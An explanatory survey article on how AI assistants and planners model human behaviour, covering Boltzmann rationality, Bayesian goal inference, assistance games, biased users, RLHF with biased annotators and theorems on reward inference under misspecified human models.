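# Wrong models of human behaviour in AI planners and assistants

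## How an assistant uses a model of the person it helps

Robot arms for people with motor impairments, driver-assistance software, computer partners in games and chat assistants all work alongside a person. To be useful, they need a human model, which is an assumption about how the person chooses actions given their goals and situation. Researchers commonly assume that people act optimally, or optimally except for random mistakes. But people also repeat the same mistakes, and a system with the wrong human model can wrongly treat those mistakes as evidence of what the person wants.

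In shared control, which roboticists mostly call "shared autonomy", a person and a machine jointly steer one device. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the example of a person using a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a tissue on a cluttered table, with a cup close by. The arm's software can't directly observe which object the person wants, so it gives each candidate a probability and updates the probabilities after every push of the stick. It also adds its own motion towards the most likely object. The machine's share of control grows as its confidence rises past a threshold and as the arm nears the object. If the person lets go of the stick, the arm finishes the movement alone.

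A wrong guess does more harm than a missed chance to help. If a person wants a tissue but the assistant guesses that they want a cup, its arm pulls towards the cup. Since the cup and the tissue lie in nearly the same direction, the person may not notice until the two paths separate.

### The vocabulary of planning

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. A state is everything about the situation that is relevant to the next choice, such as the positions of the gripper and the objects. An action is a move the person can make in that state. A reward function describes what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each state. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses golf as an example. The state is the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of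 club and shot, and every shot has a reward of −1.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor is a number between zero and one that reduces the weight of later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. The value of an action is the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking it, if they choose well from then on.

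### What the model is for

A human model has two jobs, which Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, separate as inference and prediction. Inference runs from behaviour back to wants. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal and applies Bayes' rule after each action:

new probability of a goal ∝ old probability of the goal × probability that a person with that goal would take this action

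The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The assistant rescales the results so that they add up to one, which gives its posterior, the probabilities it assigns to the goals after seeing the person act. The last factor comes entirely from the human model, so an assistant with a different model could take the same push of the joystick as evidence for a different goal.

Baker and colleagues call this inverse planning, because it runs a model of the person's planning backwards. They proposed it as an account of how people read one another. For example, when a woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs the other way, an onlooker immediately starts guessing at a reason, such as a changed plan or a finished errand. Inferring a reward function in this way is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. The problem has no unique answer without further assumptions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues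 (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

To plan, the assistant also has to predict what the person will do from what they want. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot car on a three-lane road with trucks ahead in the centre and right lanes. The best plan was to merge left in front of a human-driven car, which worked because the driver would make room. A planner whose human model leaves out that reaction waits for the other car to pass. When the assistant is unsure of the person's goal, it averages its predictions over the possible goals, weighting each by its current probability.

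### Four kinds of human model

The simplest model assumes that the person always takes an action of the highest value. Early inverse reinforcement learning relied on this assumption, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls demonstration-by-expert. The model is brittle because it gives a wrong push of a joystick a probability of zero under the true goal. After one such push, Bayes' rule sets the probability of the true goal to zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

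Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality, softens this. The person picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The rationality coefficient, β (beta), sets how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0, every action is equally likely, and as β goes to infinity, the person becomes optimal. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and just over 99% at β = 5. Because β multiplies value, its meaning depends on the units of the reward. Doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged.

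The formula comes from the psychology of choice. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed as an axiom that the relative odds of picking one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. It follows that each option has some positive desirability, and that people choose it with probability equal to its share of the total. If desirability is the exponential of reward, as Bobu and colleagues set out, the result is the Boltzmann formula with β equal to 1. Economists call the same rule the multinomial logit model, and *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) describes it as extensively used in economics.

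Ziebart and colleagues derived the exponential form in a different way. They had GPS traces of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles, and wanted to infer the drivers' preferences from their routes. They described each route by counts of features, such as miles of each road type and number of left turns. Many probability distributions over routes reproduce the drivers' average counts, and the researchers chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the averages require. In that distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

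Their version applies the rule to whole routes, while others apply it to one action at a time, and the two can give different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes join two places, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The route version gives each route a probability of one third. The action version splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each.

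Luce's axiom also has an odd consequence. Bobu and colleagues imagine two equally good paths round an obstacle, one left and one right, each with probability 0.5. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path lowers the predicted probability that the person goes left to 0.25, although the person faces almost the same choice as before. Recorded data are needed to test how well the formula predicts real people.

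The model's appeal is mostly practical. Once a designer has written down the reward function, only β remains to be set. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, attribute its popularity to its needing little data and carrying over to new settings. If the furniture is moved, for example, a planner can recalculate what a person with the same wants would do. The model is still in everyday use. Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, use it with β set to 5 to let a robot arm infer which object a user wants.

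The third kind of model is easy to overlook because nobody writes it down. In self-play, a designer trains an agent with copies of itself, so it learns habits that suit partners that act as it does. Two copies learning to cook together in a simulated kitchen might settle on always passing plates over the left-hand counter, and their training wouldn't prepare them for a person who carries the plates around it. Some designers instead train the agent with a varied population of partners, but Laidlaw and Dragan note that it is hard to include enough variety to cover real people without making cooperation impossible. This method also doesn't produce an explicit human model that could be used to infer what someone wants.

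Other models are learned from human data. In behaviour cloning, researchers record what people do in many situations and train a model, by supervised learning, to reproduce the action from the situation. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) did this for house-building in a version of Minecraft. The researchers recorded five people over 18 sessions, half with the builder alone and half with an experienced player helping. The builders could see the target house as a transparent blueprint, so the researchers knew the goal behind every action. This matters because a cloned model can be used to infer a person's goal, as well as predict their actions, only if it takes the goal as an input.

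Behaviour cloning doesn't assume that people are rational, so the model can reproduce habits that appear in the data. But Laidlaw and Dragan note that the data takes a long time to collect and clean, and that the model may not transfer to settings where nobody recorded any. Errors also compound, because one wrong predicted action leads to a situation that the recorded people never reached, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. Swamy and colleagues cite the standard result that a model with error rate ε on recorded data can accumulate errors of the order of εT² over T steps. Some hybrid methods search for high-value actions but stay close to what a cloned model predicts.

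### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined inference and prediction in one formal problem, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Most researchers now call it an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the assistant (R for robot), and θ encodes the person's goal. At the start, θ is drawn from a known probability distribution, and only the person observes its value. A solution is a pair of policies that together maximise the expected discounted sum of the shared reward. Because the assistant can do well only by serving a goal it has to discover, it has a reason to watch the person and ask questions.

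The game also shows why even a perfectly rational person may not look like the optimal person assumed in early inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two office items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to this person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. A robot that expects solo-optimal behaviour, and at first considers every preference equally likely, infers a preference for paperclips and makes 90 more, for a total value of about 47.8. If the person had instead made one of each, which is worth slightly less on its own, the robot would have inferred indifference and made 50 of each, for a total of 51. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that designers should therefore expect users to depart from expert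 behaviour to teach the robot.

Researchers often fix a model of the human first, then compute the assistant's best response to it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains why this choice matters: the assistant's beliefs after an action depend on the person's entire policy, which determines how likely the action was under each goal. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve assistance games that also doesn't require the human to be rational, so a designer can use another model. Scale was another obstacle. Laidlaw and colleagues count fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier assistance games, whereas their Minecraft game has more than 10^400.

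### One update with numbers

In a simplified version of the tissue and cup example, the tissue is on the left and the cup is on the right. Each push of the stick goes left or right. A push towards the wanted object has value 1, and a push away from it has value 0. With β set to 2, the person pushes towards the wanted object 88% of the time and slips the other 12%. The arm starts with a 50% probability for each object.

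The person wants the tissue and pushes left. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they want the tissue is now 0.5 × 0.88 ÷ (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12), which is 0.88. The person then pushes right by mistake, and pushes left the next two times.

| Push | Odds, tissue to cup | Probability of tissue |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| left | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| right (a slip) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
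| left | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| left | 54.6 to 1 | 98.2% |

Each push multiplies the odds in favour of the object it points to by exp(2), about 7.4. Equivalently, it adds β times the difference in value to the log odds, the form that Tung and colleagues use. Their system commits to an object once that object's probability reaches 90%. With that threshold, the arm here commits after the fourth push. The slip's only effect is that the person has to make two extra pushes.

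The arm commits to an object as soon as pushes toward it outnumber pushes toward the other by two. If the person actually slips on 12% of pushes, independently each time, as the model assumes, the arm commits to the wrong object in 1.8% of attempts. This error rate matches the 98.2% posterior probability that the chosen object is correct.

Real tasks have more goals and messier movements, and evidence about the user's goal builds up as they move. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a noisy-rational model calibrated on 1,968 cursor movements with known targets. On 194 further movements, the model identified the right target 74.6% of the time a quarter of the way along, 91.2% at halfway and 98.7% at three quarters. Accuracy can fall when there are more objects to choose from, even if the user's errors are purely random. In simulations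 by Tung and colleagues with randomly placed objects, the final guess was right 92% of the time with two objects and 25% with eight.

The assistant's confidence matches its accuracy only if the person's slips are independent and about as frequent as β implies. A human model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the person's real behaviour. For example, the Boltzmann model is misspecified for a person who usually chooses the worse of two actions, because no non-negative β makes the worse action more likely.

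## How a repeated mistake becomes confident wrong help

The slip in the tissue and cup example did little harm, because correct pushes outnumbered slips and soon made up for it. A misunderstanding can make wrong pushes outnumber correct ones. Suppose a user wants goal A, on the left, rather than goal B, on the right. They misjudge the controls, perhaps because a camera facing them makes left and right look swapped, and press right 60% of the time.

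The assistant's model does not account for the misunderstanding. It is the same Boltzmann model that the arm uses in the tissue and cup example, but with β set to 1 instead of 2. A right press has a probability of 0.731 if the user wants B and 0.269 if they want A, so each right press adds 1 to the log-odds of B and each left press subtracts 1.

Six presses in ten add 1 to the log-odds of B and four subtract 1, so the log-odds rise by an average of 0.2 a press. In 30 presses, the user typically presses right 18 times and left 12 times. The log-odds are then 6, and the assistant is about 99.75% confident in the wrong goal.

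Purely random mistakes roughly cancel over many presses instead of building up like this. When a user's attention lapses and they press at random, they are as likely to add 1 to the log-odds as to subtract 1, so the presses they meant decide the result. If this user understood the controls and slipped as often as the model assumes, 30 presses would include about 8 slips and 22 correct presses, and the log-odds would favour A by about 14. Even a user who slipped on 40% of presses would move the assistant towards A, by an average of 0.2 a press.

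Luck matters in a short session. After 30 presses by the confused user, B is ahead in about 82% of sessions, A is ahead in about 10%, and the rest are tied. After 300 presses, B is ahead in more than 99.9%. A good starting guess helps only briefly. If the assistant starts out 99% sure of A, the presses cancel that advantage after 23 steps on average.

With only two actions, the user has to be wrong more than half the time for this to happen. In richer tasks, behaviour that looks sensible can have the same effect. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a short-sighted person on a grid with one reward nearby and another further off. The person plans only a few steps ahead, so the distant reward doesn't affect their choice, and they walk straight to the near one. A noisily rational person would do that only if the near reward were worth about as much as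 the distant one, or more, so a robot using the Boltzmann model concludes that it is. In their simulations, treating a biased person as noisily rational could leave the robot worse off than ignoring the person's behaviour.

### Where the posterior settles

The two-goal example is a case of a general result in statistics. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to a posterior when none of the available hypotheses is true. As data accumulate, the probability ends up on a limited set of hypotheses, which Berk called the asymptotic carrier. These are the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the real behaviour. KL divergence measures how badly a model predicts data from another source:

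KL divergence = sum over actions of real probability × ln(real probability ÷ model's probability)

The divergence is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right. In the example, the real probabilities are 0.6 for right and 0.4 for left. The hypothesis "the user wants B" has a divergence of about 0.04, and "the user wants A" has one of about 0.24. Both predict the presses imperfectly, but B predicts them better, so the posterior settles on B whether or not the user wants B.

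Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, explain why this is expected. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to each observation, and in the long run that product is largest for the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. The gap between the two divergences determines how quickly this happens. Here the gap is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.2, the average drift per press.

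Both of these results assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. A person steering a robot arm doesn't produce data like that, because each push changes the situation in which they make the next one. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) extends the result to observations that depend on one another, if each hypothesis's average fit per step settles down over time and the starting probabilities suit the process that produces the data. Under these conditions, a hypothesis loses probability exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between its divergence and the smallest divergence among the hypotheses.

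Berk also showed that when several hypotheses tie, the posterior may never settle. Suppose the user is so confused that they press left and right equally often. The two goals then have the same divergence, and the log-odds wander up and down, often far from zero. In about six sessions out of ten, an assistant with β set to 1 is at least 99.75% confident in one of the goals after 100 presses, and it is wrong in half of those sessions.

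In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) derive formal bounds on how far off an inferred reward can be for a given divergence between the assumed human model and actual human behaviour.

Accurate predictions are weak evidence that the assistant has the right goal. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model in which this person strongly likes cigarettes will predict each day's behaviour very well, but an assistant relying on it would keep them supplied with cigarettes.

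### Why tuning the rationality coefficient doesn't cure a bias

Lowering β makes the assistant treat each press as weaker evidence, but the average drift still favours B for any β above zero, because β multiplies the evidence from every press by the same amount. Halving β to 0.5, for example, halves the drift from 0.2 to 0.1 a press.

Fitting β to the data doesn't help either. The combination of goal and β that best predicts the presses is goal B with β equal to ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.405. It predicts right presses exactly 60% of the time, so its divergence is zero. With goal A, the best fit is β = 0, which predicts 50%. The fitted model therefore describes the user's behaviour perfectly but has the wrong goal.

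The table shows what happens if the assistant commits to a goal once its confidence reaches 90%, starting from even odds.

| β | Change in log-odds per press | Confidence in B after 18 right and 12 left presses | Lead in presses needed to commit | Sessions in which it commits to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.75% | 3 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 95.3% | 5 | 88% |
| 0.405 (fitted) | 0.405 | 91.9% | 6 | 92% |

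With a lower β, the assistant is less confident after any given set of presses, but it chooses the wrong goal, B, more often when it commits. At the fitted value it waits for about 25 presses on average, compared with about 8 at β = 1. It is wrong more often because a longer run of biased presses points to B more reliably. The delay helps only if the user finishes the task or corrects the assistant before it commits.

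There is a case for a low β, though. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) show that an assistant's posterior becomes more concentrated as β rises, and that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially with β. They therefore advise designers who can't measure β to guess too low rather than too high.

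They also found that fitting β often helped, even with biased people. This is consistent with the example because they fitted β differently. In their calibration phase, the researchers tell people which reward to pursue and then measure how well they pursue it. If a designer did this with the confused user, asking them to reach A and watching them press right 60% of the time, the best available β would be zero. The assistant would then learn nothing from the presses and stay at 50% for each goal, which would do no harm.

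*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about people who consistently prefer a worse option. Offered $100 for certain or an 80% chance of $130, people tend to take the $100, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. No β makes the Boltzmann model favour the $100; at best, the model gives both options the same probability.

How much calibration helps depends on the bias. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, calibration reduced errors for short-sighted people and for people who judge an experience by its most intense moment, but it made no difference for people who overestimate their chances of a good outcome. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than a model of the actual bias. Calibration also improved what a robot learned from the demonstrations of seven real people using deliberately slippery controls. That result is encouraging,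 but seven people are too few to show much about which human biases calibration can handle.

The same problem affects language models. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between two answers and a reward model learns scores that explain their choices. The usual formula for this is the Boltzmann model with two options. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, paired correct answers with biased ones, using test questions about cognitive biases such as anchoring, where people cling to the first piece of information they saw. To simulate biased annotators, they labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four.

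A model trained on these labels with a fixed β gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. The untrained model was correct 42.4% of the time. The value of β made no difference because the reward model scores the biased answer higher in every case. Under the formula, a 3-to-1 preference for the biased answer requires a gap of about 1.1 points when β = 1 and about 11 points when β = 0.1.

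Horter and colleagues then gave each label its own β, using another language model to estimate how likely the chosen answer was to reflect a bias. Accuracy rose to 67.6%. When there are three biased labels for every correct one, a correct label needs more than three times the β of a biased one to reverse the preference, and setting β that way requires knowing which labels to distrust. The gains depended heavily on how well the judging model recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where it did little better than chance, accuracy rose by at most one point. So the improvement came from new information about the bias, which a single β for all the labels can't supply.

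### When the assistant knows the goal but not the next move

An assistant can also give the wrong help when it knows exactly what the person wants. Laidlaw and Dragan describe a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter has taken route A four days running. The Boltzmann model still predicts route B for day five, because it treats each choice as independent of earlier ones once the goal and the current situation are known. An assistant that used this prediction to order the commuter's coffee would pick a café on route B every morning, even if the commuter kept taking route A.

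The commuter example shows a prediction error and the two-goal example shows an inference error, so they need different remedies. A model that learned from repetition would soon expect route A, because the commuter's past behaviour contains the information needed to correct the prediction. But more presses from the confused user only strengthen the wrong inference, unless the assistant changes its human model.

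Prediction errors can be dangerous. Kwon and colleagues imagine a self-driving car waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver, whose light has just turned yellow. The driver would probably make it through, but the small risk of a ticket or a crash makes stopping the better choice. A self-driving car that assumes the driver is noisily rational predicts that the driver will stop, and starts its turn. If the driver likes to take risks and speeds up, the two cars collide.

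Whether a wrong prediction does harm depends on whether the AI and the person want the same thing. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small game trees. In each, an AI agent and then a person each choose left or right. The agent assumes the person will play perfectly.

In the competitive game, the person tries to keep the agent's score as low as possible. The agent goes right, expecting the person to go left, which would give the agent 3 points. The person mistakenly goes right instead, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score. The agent goes left because the best reply would give both players 8 points. The person mistakenly goes left too, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

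The score the agent expects is a minimum in the competitive game, where an opponent's mistake can only raise it, but a maximum in the cooperative game, where a partner's mistake can only lower it. A better prediction could have changed the agent's choice. Suppose its other move had guaranteed 5 points. Going left would then score higher on average only if the person found the right reply more than 57% of the time.

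Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why agents trained by self-play could beat human experts at games like Go without training with humans. That success is weak evidence of how well such an agent would work with a person. Their example comes from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players make and deliver soup. One pot of soup is ready and another still needs an onion. The best plan is for the person to add the onion while the agent fetches a dish and serves the finished soup. But the person is standing near the dishes and seems about to pick one up. An agent that expects perfect play assumes they will turn round and get the onion, so it keeps heading for its own dishes. Although both players know the goal, they both end up fetching a dish, and the second pot stays unfinished. Carroll and colleagues later tested agents with real players in this game.

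### Biases that need different models

A designer who wants to replace the Boltzmann model has to decide what causes the mistakes. One possible cause is a false belief about how the world works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, point out that actions that look poor in the real world can be nearly optimal in the world the user imagines. For example, people tend to underestimate inertia, so they may steer a drifting spacecraft as if it would stop when they let go of the controls.

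The confused user in the two-goal example has a false belief of this kind. Suppose the assistant learned that this user presses right 60% of the time when they want A and left 60% of the time when they want B. Each right press would add 0.405 to the log-odds of A, and the same 30 presses would make the assistant about 92% confident in the correct goal.

An assistant struggles to learn what someone believes about the controls if it doesn't know what they are trying to do. Reddy and colleagues therefore first have users perform one or, preferably, several tasks with known goals. With a single task, the assistant could explain any behaviour by supposing that the user thinks every button leads straight to the goal. Their method also assumes that the user's beliefs stay fixed, so it is better suited to someone who still finds the controls confusing after practice than to someone who is learning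 quickly.

Short-sightedness is a different problem, because the person may understand the world perfectly well. Evans and colleagues consider people who would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. On day 30, they change their minds and take the $100. Someone like this might set off for a vegetarian café but stop at a doughnut shop on the way. Someone who expects the temptation might take a longer road to avoid the shop, and an assistant could wrongly infer that they like walking. Evans and colleagues gave their model three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. It assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café, while a model without this kind of inconsistency inferred that they preferred doughnuts.

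People also misjudge risk, as the $100 example shows. Kwon and colleagues model this with cumulative prospect theory, from behavioural economics, in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and may care more about losses than about equal gains. They adjust the rewards and probabilities to reflect this, then apply the Boltzmann formula to the results, so the model can predict that a person will usually choose the worse option.

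Habit may involve no planning. A habit depends on what an action has led to in the past, so a person can know that something has changed and still do what they always did. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) cites research on virtual mazes in which most people who had repeated a route nine times then missed half of the shortcuts that opened up. Human observers also underestimate the effect of habit. In the paper's own experiment, people saw a map on which a commuter took the same route eight times before a shortcut opened, and 86% predicted that the commuter would use the shortcut. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a model in which the person follows a habitual policy with some probability and otherwise chooses according to the Boltzmann formula.

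The right help depends on which of these explanations is true. If a commuter ignores a new shortcut because they don't know it exists, the assistant should mention it. If they know about it but take the old road out of habit, a reminder just before the turning would be more useful. If they prefer the old road, the assistant should leave them alone. A few observations often aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities, as Evans and colleagues found with both their model and human judges. But the assistant may not need to know every detail of the bias. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still inferred rewards much better than one using the Boltzmann model.

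## What theory says about how accurate the model must be

No designer will ever have a perfect model of a person, so it matters whether a nearly right model leads an assistant to infer a nearly right reward. If it does, each improvement in the model makes the assistant more reliable, but this isn't assured if a tiny flaw can reverse the inferred reward. Theorists have proved results in both directions, using different sets of allowed reward functions and different measures of error.

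### Behaviour alone fits every reward

Instead of assuming a human model, an assistant might try to learn from behaviour both what a person wants and how they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this can't work without further assumptions. They call whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy a "planner", which includes the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, such as one that produces the same policy whatever the person wants.

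Suppose someone takes tea rather than coffee every morning. Three explanations fit perfectly:

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Best help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | 1 | 0 | Bring tea |
| Picks the worst option | −1 | 0 | Bring coffee |
| Has no preferences and takes tea anyway | 0 | 0 | Bring either |

All three explanations predict tea every morning, so watching for longer can't separate them. Watching the person in other situations doesn't help either, because the same three explanations work for any set of choices. The problem remains even if the observer already knows the person's whole policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. They also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible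 shortfall.

Preferring the simplest explanation gives the assistant little reason to reject the second and third explanations, even if they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. An explanation's planner and reward together produce the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the table, so all three are close to the minimum length. For the first, the extra code gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

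A realistic explanation of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay, and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Flipping the sign of the reward and having the planner undo the flip adds almost nothing to the length, so even the right explanation has an opposite that is about as simple.

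This part of the argument is less secure than the basic result. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one. They also conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and give supporting arguments but no proof.

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. An assistant needs such assumptions too, and one way to get them is from tasks in which researchers already know what the person wants, such as the calibration tasks that Ghosal and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues used. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes several methods of this kind. These methods avoid the unanswerable question by making a more modest assumption, that people plan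 the same way for their own goals as for goals a researcher sets.

### What the right planner still leaves open

Even an assistant with a perfect model of a person can't fully recover that person's reward function. Suppose a person can go straight home, which is worth 1, or see the dentist first. The visit costs 90 now and brings a benefit of 100 one step later. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, the visit is worth −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0. They would make the same choices if the visit had no cost and no benefit, so the assistant can't tell from their choices which reward function they have.

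The general form of this ambiguity is potential shaping. Give every state a number, Φ, and change the reward for each step by this amount:

change in reward = discount factor × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour in one environment determines a reward over states and actions only up to shaping, however much data there is. Shaping changes the rewards along the person's path, but each change cancels against the next, so the person has no reason to act differently.

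This is harmless while the environment stays the same, because shaping doesn't change how policies rank. It can do harm when the assistant uses the reward in a new environment. Watching the person in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that the learned reward will transfer if the environments' transition probabilities differ enough to be linearly independent.

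### A tiny error that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues set this ambiguity aside by assuming that a single reward fits the data best. They describe the reward by parameters θ, and the assistant picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under its human model. They then ask how far this θ can be from the true one when the human model is slightly wrong.

Hong and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that, in tasks with continuous actions, even a tiny error in the human model can lead an assistant to infer a badly wrong reward. The theorem uses a strict measure of model error, requiring the KL divergence between the person and the model to stay below a limit, ε, in every state and for every possible reward. For any such task, any human model, any recorded actions and any ε above zero, there is a possible person who stays within this limit and for whom each recorded action is the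 most probable one. Yet the squared error in the reward the assistant infers for that person is more than half the largest squared distance between any two rewards under consideration.

The proof constructs this person from the assistant's model. It chooses a true reward far from the one the assistant will infer, then changes the person's behaviour for that reward only, making actions in a tiny interval around each recorded action far more probable.

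Hong and colleagues give an example, slightly adapted here, in which a person makes a single choice of a number between 0 and 1. When θ is near 1, high numbers earn more, and when θ is near 0, low numbers do. The person behaves exactly as the model predicts unless θ is below 0.001, in which case they overweight a tiny interval around 0.99 by a factor of a billion. If the only observed choice is 0.99, the assistant infers that θ is near 1 when it is really near 0.

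The person can still be close to the model because the interval is so narrow. If it is 10⁻¹² wide, only about 6 choices in 10,000 fall inside it, and the KL divergence is about 0.01. The narrowness also makes the result less alarming than it looks, because someone who recorded this person would hardly ever get the data that the proof requires. The recorded action is the person's most probable one only in the sense that no other point has a higher probability density. Hong and colleagues describe the construction as adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice.

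### When a small error stays small

Their Theorem 3 is the good news. It applies if the person's policy and the assistant's model are both strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with a constant c above zero. Then:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average KL divergence

The average on the left is over the datasets the person might produce, and the average on the right is over the states they visit, with the divergence measured at their true reward. The model can therefore be badly wrong about situations that rarely come up. Because the theorem bounds the squared error, cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the bound on the error.

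Log-concavity means that if you plot the logarithm of the probability of one action in one state against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The curve therefore can't fall and then rise again. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never make that person switch to vanilla.

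The condition can fail even for sensible behaviour. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. A person who goes up might therefore have a low θ or a high one, and a small change in the model could switch the inference from one to the other.

A version of the joystick task illustrates the bound. The parameter θ, which ranges from −1 to 1, is how much more the user values the right-hand object than the left-hand one. The assistant uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The user wants the left-hand object (θ = −1), but their hand drifts slightly, as if pressing right were worth 0.1 more than it is. They press right 28.9% of the time, rather than the 26.9% expected under the model. The KL divergence between the actual and modelled behaviour is about 0.001, so the theorem limits the squared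 error in the inferred θ to about 0.011. With plenty of data, the assistant infers that θ is −0.9, a squared error of 0.01.

The theorem gives no such guarantee for the confused user in the two-goal example, who presses right 60% of the time. The divergence is 0.24, and the bound allows a squared error of at least 2.4. An error of 1 is enough to erase the user's preference, and a larger error reverses it. So an assistant can be confidently wrong about how to help without contradicting the theorem, which guarantees accuracy only when the model predicts the person well.

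The constant c matters as much as the divergence, and c is small when behaviour barely responds to the reward. If the assistant in this example set β to 0.1, the same divergence would allow a squared error about 80 times as large.

Hong and colleagues also work out how much divergence two particular biases can cause. For someone with false beliefs about how the world responds to their actions:

average KL divergence ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × Δ ÷ (1 − discount factor)²

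Here Δ is the largest gap between the believed and the assumed transition probabilities for any one action, adding up the differences over all possible next states. For someone who is more short-sighted than the model assumes:

average KL divergence ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × gap between the discount factors ÷ ((1 − model's factor) × (1 − person's factor))

In both cases a smaller bias guarantees a smaller divergence, but the limits are very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 in the model and 0.97 in the person, the second formula gives a limit of 500, which almost any behaviour would satisfy. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether realistic biases cause large errors.

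### Tests in gridworlds and Lunar Lander

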